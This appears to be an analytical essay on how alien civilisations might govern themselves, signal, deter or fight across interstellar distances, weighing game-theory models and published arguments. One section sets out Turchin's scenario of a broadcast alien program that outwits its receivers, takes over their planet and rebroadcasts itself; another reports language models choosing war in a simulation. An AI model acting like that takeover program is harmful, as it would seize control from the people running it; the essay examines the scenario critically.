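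The influenced region is the space a civilisation does not control but where its wishes or expected reactions affect what others do. A young civilisation might leave a star alone because it expects an older one to object, even if the older one has no ship within a thousand light years. Influence often takes fewer resources than control. On Earth, strong states have frequently got their way with weaker ones without governing them.

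Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* reports a much broader version of this idea, in which the powers that dominate the cosmos may have preferences about regions they control less. These preferences affect what others do only if others know or guess them and have some reason to care. Because punishment cannot be relied on to arrive in time, the extent of the influenced region depends largely on what its inhabitants believe.

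### Holding a civilisation together

A civilisation faces the same delays with its own settlements. A settlement that sent a question across the Milky Way would wait about 175,000 years for the answer, more than half the time that modern humans have existed. In that time, settlements would drift apart in their laws, languages and aims, and digital minds might drift faster than people because they could edit themselves. A new law would reach the furthest outposts tens of thousands of years late, and the central government might have repealed it by then. Different parts of the civilisation would always live under different versions of the law, and some would receive orders about problems that had ended long ago.

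Splinter groups are another difficulty. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg have argued that even a civilisation whose members mostly oppose expansion may not prevent it, because a small group can launch its own ships once they are cheap enough. In the interview, Sandberg says more generally that somebody will eventually try nearly every possible technology, however stupid the idea. He adds that central control of science and technology has rarely worked very well. If governments struggle with this on one planet, they would struggle far more with settlements they can't reach for centuries. Anyone who signs a treaty with such a civilisation couldn't be sure that it can make its distant settlements comply.

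This suggests that no government could span more than a few star systems. A civilisation that looked like one huge state from far away would be many small states with a common ancestor. A larger union might survive if it needed very few decisions, for example if it had only one rule, about borders, and each member enforced it locally. Otherwise, a stranger who wanted peace would have to make it separately with each state.

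The main reply is that AI could hold a policy fixed as no human institution has. Engineers can copy a program exactly, and outposts could compare their copies and repair any that had changed. Turchin and Denkenberger rely on something like this in describing an alien "seed AI", a program that learns rapidly while preserving its goals. Copies of one AI would also need fewer orders, since each could often work out what the others would do.

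If this reply is right, even a civilisation of 70,000 galaxies could keep a treaty. But a program that learns also changes, and no one has shown how to guarantee that its goals stay the same as it improves. Even copies with identical goals can make opposite decisions if they have different information, and an outpost that meets a stranger knows things the centre won't learn for 250 million years. Identical copies share the same flaws, so a trick that fools one outpost should fool the next unless a warning arrives first. It seems more plausible that AI could preserve a few simple rules, such as never crossing a certain line, than a whole civilisation's way of making decisions.

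### A simulation with language models

AI systems would probably be making decisions based on old news, so it would be useful to know how delay affects them. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to find out using CosmoAgent, a game in which the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play civilisations. Each civilisation has five resources, including technology and military strength, and in every round the model decides how much each will grow, within a fixed total. It can also make friendly approaches to civilisations it has discovered, cooperate with them, refuse to cooperate or launch a war of annihilation. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least twice its target's military strength.

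The civilisations start as pacifist, militarist or isolationist. Xue and colleagues compared games with instant news to games in which news arrived late by a number of rounds that depended on distance. They then counted how often the delay altered a decision:

| Starting outlook | Actions towards others, GPT-4 | Actions towards others, GPT-3.5 | Whether to mobilise for war, GPT-4 | Whether to mobilise for war, GPT-3.5 |
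|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 21% | 9% | 56% | 13% |
| Militarist | 62% | 37% | 27% | 22% |
| Isolationist | 49% | 18% | 30% | 17% |

Militarists declared war as soon as they found another civilisation if news was instant. When news arrived late, they still attacked weaker civilisations directly but built up their forces before attacking an equal or stronger one. This build-up could help the target if it used the time to arm or find allies, and hurt it if it carried on as before.

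This provides almost no evidence about real civilisations. The militarists attacked because Xue and colleagues told them in the prompt that they must strike first or be eliminated. The paper calls this behaviour "hard-coded". Some of the civilisations are also named after famous fictional ones, such as the Klingons, so the models may have been copying stories.

The experiment doesn't reveal much about AI either. The percentages don't show whether delay made the models more or less peaceful. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions might have changed without any delay, and the paper gives no baseline for this alongside its percentages. GPT-4 changed its actions towards others between 1.7 and 2.7 times as often as GPT-3.5 did. Since two successive models differed this much, there is little reason to expect the far more capable systems that have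 since replaced them to behave like either.

### Messages that carry programs

A civilisation could transmit an agent as a program, rather than send it by ship, to make decisions on the spot. According to Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), the physicist Richard Carrigan estimated that a human mind amounts to about a gigabyte of data, which radio could carry between stars. At 100 bits per second, the rate in Turchin's example, a gigabyte takes about two and a half years to send. To send a message over billions of light years, a civilisation could use a billion stars across a galaxy as pixels, enclosing some of them to make a picture. Turchin puts the picture's capacity at about a gigabyte, but if each star is simply visible or hidden, it would hold only an eighth of that.

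Such a program could serve as an envoy. The receiver would run it and negotiate with it, so an exchange of offers that would otherwise take 200 years might take a second. The sender would have to promise in advance to honour whatever the envoy accepted. The envoy would be in a weak position, though, because it would run on the receiver's computer. The receiver could read the envoy's code to find the worst terms it would accept, or make a thousand copies, bargain with each and keep the best result. A cautious sender would therefore give its envoy little authority.

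The program may be an attack on the receiver. The astronomer Fred Hoyle used this idea in the novel *A for Andromeda*, and Turchin has developed it in detail. In Turchin's scenario, someone builds a beacon that is obviously artificial and visible over enormous distances. Astronomers study it and find a weaker signal nearby that repeats a long string of ones and zeros. The string contains pictures, because eyes have evolved dozens of times on Earth and anyone who can build a radio telescope can probably understand an image. Pictures of electronic parts next to symbols teach the receivers to read circuit diagrams, and the diagrams describe a simple computer. The rest of the message is a program for that computer. Once running, the program outwits the receivers, takes over their planet and uses it to transmit the same message to others.

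The program can't start itself, so the message must give its recipients a reason to run it. It might offer cures for every disease, power over other recipients, protection from a common enemy or access to a galactic internet. Turchin admits such an offer could be genuine. He expects most people to see the danger but thinks someone would take the risk, particularly if many groups had the message. If one country were known to be decoding a signal from the Andromeda galaxy, others would rush to point telescopes there for fear of missing an advantage. This is one of the more convincing parts of the scenario because it depends only on how people behave.

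Carrigan suggested that a signal might infect the computers that process SETI data. The earliest objections came from programmers, who replied that those computers keep data separate from programs and that aliens couldn't guess the design of human software. World of Weird Things' *how not to download a sinister alien a.i* (2010) dismisses Turchin's warning on similar grounds, calling communication with alien AI or machinery nearly impossible. These objections work well against a signal that has to infect unfamiliar computers unaided, but in Turchin's scenario the message gives people instructions for building or simulating the right computer. He still has to assume that a program small enough to transmit could learn to outwit a species its makers had never met.

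Turchin also argues that most messages from space are probably malicious, because each planet they capture becomes another transmitter. For such messages to multiply like a virus, each captured planet must capture more than one other on average. That depends on how many civilisations are within range and how many of them run the program, both of which are unknown. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a species is vulnerable only for the short time between building computers and developing its own advanced AI. A transmitter that runs for billions of years could still catch each new species as it passes through that stage.

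The attack also makes sense only where signals arrive long before ships. In 2010, Turchin, in *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, assumed that the senders would be between a thousand and a million light years away, close enough for radio but too far for travel. Yet a probe moving at a tenth of light speed would cover those distances in 10,000 to 10 million years, which is very little time in the models of expanding civilisations. If a civilisation expands at speed *v*, the share of the volume within reach of its signals that its ships have not yet reached is

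1 − (*v*/*c*)³

If a civilisation starts signalling when it begins to expand in all directions at a constant speed, the share of the volume its signals have reached that it has not yet reached itself is 87.5% at half light speed, 27% at nine-tenths and 3% at 99%. If expanding civilisations are fast, as Hanson and colleagues argue from the empty sky, few species would hear from one long before it arrived.

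The silence is also evidence against the scenario, since an attacker looking for victims would want to be noticed. Turchin names fast radio bursts and a star that dims irregularly as possible beacons, but no one has shown that either is artificial. Strong transmitters of the kind the Los Angeles team looked for are rare or absent in the part of the galaxy it searched. Turchin replies that even if Earth is probably the only inhabited planet, the small chance of others dominates the analysis of the risk. All the risk does come from that case, but if the chance of aliens is small, the total risk is small too.

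SETI astronomer Seth Shostak told Turchin that he knew of the risk of downloading alien AI but did not consider it serious. In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, an earlier version of the argument, Turchin says he does not want to ban SETI and does not think disaster is inevitable. His later paper recommends that whoever finds a signal should keep its content and source secret, run no alien programs, jam dangerous signals and wait until humanity has its own AI.

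In 2006, Carrigan called for scientists to decontaminate signals, or make sure they are harmless before using them. Turchin cites work by Michael Hippke, who concluded that no one could do this with certainty for a complex message. The space magazine Supercluster reports that, under a draft declaration on how to handle a discovery, scientists should follow best practices for "safe, reliable and resilient" data handling and archive everything securely. Keeping the message secret might be harder than storing it safely, because anyone with a good enough telescope could receive it once they knew where to point it.

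## Hiding, striking first and deterrence

Turchin's malicious signal works only if somebody runs the program it carries. A civilisation that wanted to destroy a neighbour could instead launch a heavy object at it at very high speed. According to the "dark forest" argument, any prudent civilisation would do this as soon as it found a neighbour.

The name comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, which came out in Chinese in 2008 and in English in 2015. The Higgs Centre for Theoretical Physics' *The Fermi Paradox* explains the image: each civilisation is like a hunter at night who dares not light a torch, because whoever notices it might be harmless or might shoot. The argument has four premises:

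1. Every civilisation puts its own survival first.
2. No civilisation can tell what another intends, or what the other believes about its own intentions.
3. Technology can advance so suddenly that a harmless neighbour may become a deadly one before anyone notices.
4. A civilisation runs less risk by destroying a neighbour than by leaving it alone.

If all four are true, a civilisation should destroy those it finds and hide from the rest. *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* (Andrews, 2025) presents this as one proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old universe shows no sign of aliens.

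Scientists have had similar ideas. The economist Thomas Schelling described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" between nuclear powers in 1960. In 2011, Kent suggested that something like natural selection removes species that advertise themselves. MIT Technology Review's *Interstellar Predation Could Explain Fermi Paradox* (2011) describes a similar process, in which civilisations compete for scarce resources and those that keep quiet survive.

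The dark forest argument explains why we haven't detected other civilisations only if almost all of them hide, including those strong enough to be safe without hiding. The case for acting on the argument depends mostly on the claim that striking is the safer choice. Sudden advances in technology don't clearly support that claim, because they endanger the attacker too. If a weapon takes 200 years to arrive, the target could overtake the attacker in that time.

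### When striking first pays

A small game shows what the argument needs. Suppose a civilisation values lasting peace at 1 and its own destruction at 0. If it waits, its neighbour destroys it with probability *q*, so waiting is worth 1 − *q*. If it strikes, it pays a cost *c*, and there is a chance *r* that the victim's retaliation destroys it, so striking is worth 1 − *r* − *c*. Striking pays only if

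*q* > *r* + *c*

With *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.35. A civilisation that estimates a 20% chance that its neighbour will destroy it should wait, because a strike would carry a 30% chance of being destroyed.

But *q* depends on what the neighbour expects, and the neighbour is making the same calculation. Both wait if each is confident that the other will, but both strike if each expects an attack, even though both would have preferred peace. Philosophers and political scientists call this a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would attack each other out of fear. A civilisation with no idea what its neighbour will do might put the chance of an attack at one half. That is above the threshold in this example, so it strikes. Game theorists call striking the "risk-dominant" choice here.

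Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that contact could set off this trap. They start from the view that words get their meaning from how speakers use them in context. On this view, learning an unknown language requires interacting with its speakers and watching what they do, which isn't possible through an exchange of signals between stars. Two civilisations that can't understand each other can't calm each other's fears, so both may choose the risk-dominant option and destroy each other. They conclude that people underestimate the danger of contact, and that it would be dangerous to spread information about an alien civilisation's location.

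Their analysis is informal, and its result depends on the payoffs. If *r* + *c* were above one half, waiting would be the risk-dominant choice, and two civilisations that had never understood each other's messages could still live in peace. Translation may also matter less than they suggest, because even with a shared language, neither side could easily verify the other's promises.

The game overstates the value of striking between stars, because a strike can't stop weapons that the neighbour has already launched. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the neighbour launches a fatal attack before the strike lands. The striker then survives with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.42.

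Others may also see the strike and decide that the striker is too dangerous to leave alone. If there is a 20% chance that a witness destroys the striker, the threshold in the original game rises to 0.49. Many witnesses who are each unlikely to destroy the striker have the same effect as one who is likely to. With 20 independent witnesses, each with a 2% chance of destroying the striker, the threshold is 0.58.

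### Deterrence between stars

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) uses the Cold War to estimate how dangerous a first strike would be for the attacker. In 1954, a study group working for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. The argument, similar to that of the dark forest, was that if war is bound to come and the enemy is growing more dangerous, it is better to fight now. The plan's opponents won, partly because some Soviet weapons would almost certainly have survived to hit American cities.

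Korhonen doubts that a very advanced civilisation would bother to attack, because it would gain no security by destroying humans who could never harm it. He worries more about civilisations that can send weapons between stars but still live in a single system, where one attack might destroy them. A weapon could be as simple as a one-tonne craft moving at half light speed, which carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. He calculates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might spot a large probe approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

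He assumes that civilisations weigh risks and benefits, that technology eventually reaches practical limits, and that neither attack nor defence is ever certain to work. An attacker has to find every settlement that could hit back, and must rely on old information. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attack at nearly light speed would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it.

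The attacker could also misjudge how strong its target is. Korhonen suggests that a sixteenth-century captain who saw the sailing boats off a modern seaside resort might think his war galleon was safe. A powerful civilisation might imitate a weak one to lure hostile neighbours into the open and destroy them.

Survivors of an attack could rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 survivors, growing by 1% a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years at 1% and about 700 at 2%, but either is a short time for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.

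He then multiplies the chances that the attacker identifies the right targets, hits them hard enough and permanently destroys the ability to retaliate, and that no third civilisation steps in. If each is 95%, the chance that something goes wrong is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

With 90% for each, the probability is 0.34. Korhonen treats this as the chance of being attacked in return and thinks it would make most civilisations hesitate. He notes that a recent study of nuclear strategy considered the ability to destroy ten cities an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities hold only about 8% of the country's people.

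Korhonen's percentages are invented, as he more or less admits by leaving readers to judge whether an attacker could reach them. His formula also treats every failure as leading to punishment, although some survivors would be too weak or too frightened to retaliate. More importantly, he never estimates *q*, the danger of waiting. If the chance of punishment is 0.185 and the strike itself involves a loss of 0.05, a civilisation that puts its neighbour's chance of destroying it above about 24% should still attack. The calculation shows that a first strike is a serious gamble, which refutes the claim that every rational civilisation would attack on sight, but it doesn't show that such attacks would be rare.

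The case for deterrence gets much stronger once a civilisation has spread. If an attack has an independent 95% chance of destroying each settlement, its chance of destroying all of them is about 60% for ten settlements and 0.6% for a hundred. The dark forest argument therefore applies best to civilisations like ours, which others might detect but which have nowhere else to live. Korhonen thinks humanity could have its first permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years.

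*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes aliens who value civilisations in general and fear that humanity will destroy others as it expands. They might notice how quickly greenhouse gases are changing Earth's atmosphere and strike early, while humans are still easy to destroy. They might do this even if they had no fear for themselves, and the threat of retaliation might not stop them if they thought they were protecting many others.

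### Killer probes

A civilisation could avoid acting on outdated information by stationing weapons in advance. Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* novels, which began in 1963, gave their name to the hypothesis that the galaxy is silent because self-replicating probes have destroyed everyone else. Lifeboat Foundation's *Berserker hypothesis* (2023) attributes the idea to no single author and describes it as a gradual response to Hart and Tipler's argument that the absence of probes means there are no aliens. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting, applied game theory to the scenario.

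In the small game, a killer probe lowers *r*. It can watch a planet from nearby and attack before the inhabitants have any means of striking back. Its makers may also be so far away that the inhabitants never learn who sent it.

Our survival is hard to explain if hostile probes are everywhere. Korhonen points out that an ancient hostile civilisation would have had time to put sentinels in most star systems, and that waiting until its victims had advanced technology would be a serious mistake. Radio signals have been leaking from Earth for about a century, so a nearby probe listening for them should already have detected them. The probes might instead be waiting for a later sign, such as the launch of self-replicating craft from Earth, but there is no evidence for this.

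Killer probes might not clear the galaxy of other probes. Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) reproduces a comment by Robin Hanson, who quotes a paper's finding that "significant quantities of prey probes" could persist throughout the galaxy. Hanson concludes that killer probes don't explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. They could still endanger a young civilisation even if they haven't wiped out everyone else.

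### Players nobody has identified

A witness makes striking more dangerous only if it punishes strikers. Some unseen civilisation might instead attack those that look too weak to fight, or destroy the troublesome neighbour itself. Suppose a third party has a 20% chance of destroying the civilisation that has to decide, and the other numbers in the small game stay the same:

| When the third party attacks | Striking pays if *q* is above |
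|---|---|
| Never | 0.35 |
| Only if the civilisation strikes | 0.49 |
| Only if the civilisation waits | 0.19 |
| Whatever the civilisation does | 0.36 |

The same 20% can make striking look better or worse, depending on what prompts the attack.

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that unseen civilisations give a reason for hope. Finding one civilisation close by would suggest that there are many more we haven't seen. Since these others haven't destroyed us, some mechanism may be restraining them. Two neighbours who both reasoned this way would each think an attack unlikely, and so could avoid striking first out of fear. Our own survival is weak evidence for such a mechanism, because we couldn't have observed our own destruction. A neighbour's survival is better evidence, since nothing guaranteed that we would find it alive. But Jebari and Asker don't settle what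 the mechanism is, and each side would have to trust that the other had reached the same conclusion.

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the computer scientist Dam (2026) asks how well conclusions about a known neighbour hold when other, undiscovered civilisations may exist. Ten of the 16 earlier treatments Dam examined assume that every relevant civilisation is already known. In Dam's model, a civilisation that has located a neighbour can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The civilisation wants to survive for as many time steps as possible, and it can never be sure that it has found all its neighbours.

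Let *m* be the number of extra steps that the better of two courses would give if nobody unseen did anything. Let *a* be the chance of getting through a step without an attack, and *n* the number of steps after the present one. When an unseen player could respond by the next step, the better course is sure to stay better, whatever else the civilisation believes, only while the probability *w* that someone unseen acts satisfies

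*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

"Acting" here means attacking the civilisation, helping it or striking its neighbour. Dam proves that the limit is always below one half.

It applies even when the neighbour is certain to attack. In Dam's main example, each of the neighbour's attacks works 99% of the time, the civilisation's own strikes work 90% of the time, and *a* is 0.9. Over the present step and two later ones, the civilisation can expect to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Despite this advantage to striking, the limit on *w* is only 0.445. It falls to 0.398 with six later steps and to 0.039 with 200.

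A civilisation may have reason not to strike its neighbour first, because someone unseen might destroy the neighbour anyway, then help the civilisation if it had held back and attack it if it had struck. In that case, striking would gain the civilisation almost nothing and leave it much worse off.

Striking can be right even when *w* is above the limit. The proof requires only that some possible belief would reverse the answer, and that belief can be as contrived as the example. A civilisation with good reason to expect particular behaviour from unseen players could still reach a firm conclusion. But neither striking nor restraint can be said to be right whoever else is out there, so Korhonen's witnesses don't settle the question.

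Distance helps the striker because unseen players can't respond until they see the strike. Over six later steps, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no response can arrive before the fifth. But the striker can't know that a response will take that long, because it may have missed a closer player.

Dam also constructs a case in which a strike protects a civilisation by revealing it. The strike attracts a weak predator, which makes the civilisation slightly less likely to be alive when a strong predator arrives, so the strong predator goes elsewhere. In the numerical example, the civilisation lasts an average of 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The result depends on numbers chosen to produce it, but it shows that being seen isn't always worse than hiding.

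### Whether to broadcast

People can already choose to reveal themselves by sending messages into space, which is usually called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) or "active SETI". In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a short description of Earth and humanity towards a star cluster thousands of light years away, mainly to show that they could.

Opponents of sending messages to aliens fear an attack by a much stronger civilisation. Baum and colleagues argue that humans, who have had radio for only about a century, would almost certainly be less advanced than any aliens they contacted and would lose a fight. They cite the Nobel Prize-winning astronomer Martin Ryle, who opposed such messages for fear of attack, and the geographer Jared Diamond, who called astronomers preparing to send them naive and even dangerous. Diamond pointed to how humans have treated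 apes and unfamiliar peoples. Koberlein, in *Place Your Bets*, replies that Europeans went to the Americas specifically to conquer and exploit, while first contact with aliens would more likely be an exchange of radio signals. That weakens the historical comparison, but aliens could attack out of fear without wanting to conquer.

Supporters of sending messages often say that nearby aliens already know about us. Baum and colleagues note that anyone within 100 light years could in principle have received early radio broadcasts. But Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020) reports that accidental radio leakage is much harder to detect than people had thought. A powerful message aimed at a particular star could therefore give its inhabitants their first evidence that anyone here has radio, even if they had already detected life from the gases in Earth's atmosphere.

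Another reason Korhonen considers broadcasting fairly safe is that an alien civilisation paranoid enough to attack must also suspect that an inviting message from a weak planet is bait. This suspicion would protect Earth only from attackers who fear someone stronger, though Korhonen thinks civilisations with nothing to fear have no motive to attack.

*Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* gives a mathematical argument for broadcasting. Its model includes civilisations that want a conversation and hostile ones that want to exploit us, and it calculates how often we should broadcast. The best frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the risk and can be extremely low, but there are so many stars that some broadcasting is still worthwhile in the model. However, each additional broadcast is another chance of reaching a hostile civilisation, and successful conversations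 with other civilisations wouldn't compensate people destroyed by a hostile one.

In a 2011 analysis, Baum and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful. Friendly aliens might share scientific knowledge or advice on avoiding catastrophe. Harm could come from an attack or by accident, for instance through disease. More of their scenarios are harmful than beneficial, but they warn that this doesn't make harm likely. They give no probabilities, so their analysis isn't enough to decide whether to broadcast.

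Baum and colleagues suggest leaving details of human biology out of messages to aliens, since hostile aliens could use them to design a weapon. They also advise against drawing attention to the damage humans have done to their environment, and against denying it, since aliens may have seen the damage and would then know we were lying.

The Planetary Society's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023) reports that Haqq-Misra thinks it is fundamentally impossible to know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. If he is right, the strongest argument for waiting is that nobody can recall a message, but people who wait can still send one later. Waiting delays any benefits, but a message to a star 100 light years away would get no reply for 200 years anyway.

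### The rules on replying

The current rules cover replies but not unprompted messages. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) tells researchers not to reply to a confirmed detection until international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. It leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the declaration wouldn't prevent another Arecibo message. It doesn't cover interstellar probes either, although Korhonen thinks the ability to travel between stars could look more threatening than a message.

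*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules developed. The academy adopted the first declaration in 1989. In 1995 its SETI committee drafted a supplement on sending messages, and in 2010 it drafted a shorter version of the main declaration. During the latest revision, the committee's task group strengthened the clause on replies in October 2024, offered a softer alternative in August 2025, and by September had returned to a plain ban pending consultation.

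The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says in its press release that the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. But Garrett and colleagues report that more than 350 people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and only 30 responded. Most of those who rated the draft liked it, but so few responses are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks, and no evidence of what the rest of humanity thinks.

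The declaration also asks discoverers to report a confirmed detection to the public promptly and fully, along with the underlying data. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis would consider the aliens' location too dangerous to spread. Once it is public, anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can reply, and the ban is voluntary. Secrecy would reduce that danger while it lasted, but it would also exclude most people from a decision that the declaration says should involve them.

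## War between civilisations that share a border

Two expanding civilisations that have met can no longer hide from each other. Each may hold thousands of galaxies, so neither can destroy the other in a single strike. They have to decide whether to stop where they met or fight for more territory.

### Where the border falls

Suppose they begin a billion light years apart, at the same time, and spread at the same speed. If each takes only what the other hasn't reached, their fronts meet halfway and the border is a flat plane, ignoring the expansion of space. If one starts *t* years earlier, the nearest part of the border lies at a distance

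*d* = (*D* + *vt*) / 2

from its home, where *D* is the distance between the two homes and *v* is the speed of both. At half light speed, a head start of 200 million years gives the earlier civilisation 550 million light years of the line between them and leaves 450 million for the later one. The border also curves around the later starter.

Small differences in speed move the border a long way. A civilisation that spreads at 51% of light speed against a rival's 50% pushes the border about 5 million light years further out, as much as it would gain from a head start of 20 million years. If it stays faster, it eventually surrounds its rival. In his talk on game theory, Sandberg lists flat borders and nearly equal technology among the factors that could prevent war. A flat border probably helps because neither side can attack from several directions at once.

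Fighting seems most likely in galaxies that both sides reach before either has filled them. If filling a galaxy takes a million years and both fronts move at half light speed, those galaxies lie within about 250,000 light years of the border. At the density of galaxies Ord uses, a stretch of border 500 million light years square would have about 130 of them. The first 500 million light years behind that stretch would have more than 100,000 galaxies on each side. Real fronts would be ragged, so both sides might contest many more than 130, but probably still a small share of the total.

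### Why the two might be equals

Both civilisations have probably been spreading for hundreds of millions of years when they meet. If technology has a ceiling, both should have reached it long before, and a head start of 200 million years would bring no better weapons. In 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg recalls a bet between Toby Ord, who thought technological progress would be over by the time people met aliens, and the late Peter Eckersley, who thought it wouldn't. Sandberg sees evidence for both views. Engineers can already get close to the best possible design when a problem is well defined, as with antennas, but software and the organisation of societies, which a war would also depend on, leave far more room for improvement.

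Two civilisations with the same knowledge could still be unequal. One might have more galaxies near the border, or be better at getting its distant settlements to join the war. One might also have designed its industry for efficiency, while the other designed it to survive an attack.

### Distance at different scales

If the two are equals, much depends on whether attacking takes more resources than defending. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. Around Earth, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Someone on Mars would have months to avoid a missile. Between stars, attack is very hard at first, but it could become easier as civilisations get better at crossing the distance. Across a galaxy, the time needed to set up a conflict may again discourage it. On the largest scales, the expansion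 of space carries the two sides apart until they can't exchange signals.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) works through one case in detail, an attack on the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that each side can use all the energy of its own galaxy and that neither can exceed the known limits of physics. Millidge, an AI researcher, says he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about particular points.

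The fastest weapon is a laser, which gives no warning because no signal can outrun its light. By Millidge's figures, a galaxy's lasers could deliver 10^35 watts to one small region, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. But the attackers would have to aim using observations that would be 5 million years old when the beam arrived. They could predict the positions of stars and planets, but not of a habitat that changes course at random.

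Suppose a habitat has changed its velocity by just 10 metres per second, in a direction its attackers can't predict. Suppose also, roughly as Millidge assumes, that the attackers' laser destroys everything within 300 kilometres of the point it is aimed at and can be re-aimed 1,000 times a second.

| Distance to the habitat | Age of the aim when the beam lands | How far off the habitat could be | Time for one laser to cover the whole area |
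|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to Mars | 25 minutes | 15 kilometres | One shot |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 6 million kilometres | 5 days |
| Across the Milky Way | 174,000 years | 55 billion kilometres | 1 million years |
| Andromeda to the Milky Way | 5 million years | 1.6 trillion kilometres | 900 million years |

With 100 billion lasers, one for each star in a large galaxy, the attackers in Andromeda could search the last of these areas in about three days. But the habitat could swerve harder or more often, and there might be billions of other habitats. Even with that many lasers, the attackers would need about 600 million years to sweep the whole disc of the Milky Way once.

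The laser would also have to be bigger than Millidge thinks. He proposes an aperture thousands of kilometres wide, but *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, points out that light spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot is 1.22*λL*/*a*, where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *a* the width of the aperture. The critique puts the necessary width at 10^14 to 10^15 metres, but for infrared light and a 300-kilometre spot, its formula gives only about 10^11 metres, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A network of emitters around a star could be that wide. The critique is more convincing when it rejects Millidge's suggestion that defenders could shelter behind a black hole. The black hole's gravity would focus some of the light onto the region behind it.

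### Projectiles and invasion ships

A projectile can steer towards a moving habitat, but it gives the defenders time to react. If they see the launch, they have

*W* = *L* (1/*v* − 1/*c*)

before it arrives. At nine-tenths of light speed, that is about 280,000 years from Andromeda. If they notice it only when it is one light hour away, they have less than seven minutes.

Defenders can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a small push will usually make it miss everything, and a laser can provide the push by burning off part of the surface. One objection in the critique is that pushing a million-tonne projectile aside would take around 10^20 joules. But at nine-tenths of light speed the projectile carries about 10^26 joules, all of which the attackers had to supply. The defenders would therefore use about a millionth as much energy, which leaves room for many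 missed shots. They would need that margin, since Millidge expects projectiles to use decoys and to split into swarms that swerve at random.

Dust also helps the defenders. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a grain hitting a craft travelling near light speed would explode like a small nuclear weapon. At nine-tenths of light speed, a milligram of dust hits with the energy of 28 tonnes of TNT. Defenders could damage projectiles, and make them easier to see, by scattering dust along their likely approaches.

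Invasion ships have to slow down before they arrive. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed, stopping from half light speed takes 242 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrives, and all that fuel has to be accelerated with the ship first. The exhaust would also point at the defenders, making the fleet visible to them for thousands of years. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against the thin gas in space, needs no fuel but would still give off a visible glow. Any invaders who survived the approach would face an enemy with factories nearby, while their own supplies were millions of light years away.

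Millidge thinks the best plan would be to map the enemy for millions of years, hit it with lasers and projectiles at the same moment, and keep firing without knowing the results. Small self-replicating probes would follow, settle in the ruins and build weapons at close range. To arrive with the lasers, projectiles travelling at nine-tenths of light speed would have to leave about 280,000 years before the lasers fire. If the defenders saw the projectiles leave, the laser attack would no longer surprise them.

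He concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage between galaxies and a smaller one within a galaxy. The critique broadly agrees but calls his reasoning circular, because he assumes that the two sides are equal. That seems too harsh, since it isn't obvious in advance that conquering an equal would take so many resources. But his result is much less informative about unequal opponents, and he accepts that a young civilisation clustered around its stars could lose nearly everything in a surprise attack. The result also assumes that nobody will invent a better weapon than people can describe today.

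### How a war or a race could use up the prize

Preparing for war can leave a civilisation worse off even if nobody attacks. In Millidge's scenario, a prepared civilisation takes its stars apart, stores the hydrogen in billions of habitats and keeps the habitats moving. This wastes energy, and minds that have to communicate over long distances think more slowly than minds packed close together.

If war comes, the winner may find little left to take. Suppose a galaxy is worth *V*, the attacker wins it with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *s* of it. Attacking pays only if

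*p*(1 − *s*)*V* > *C*

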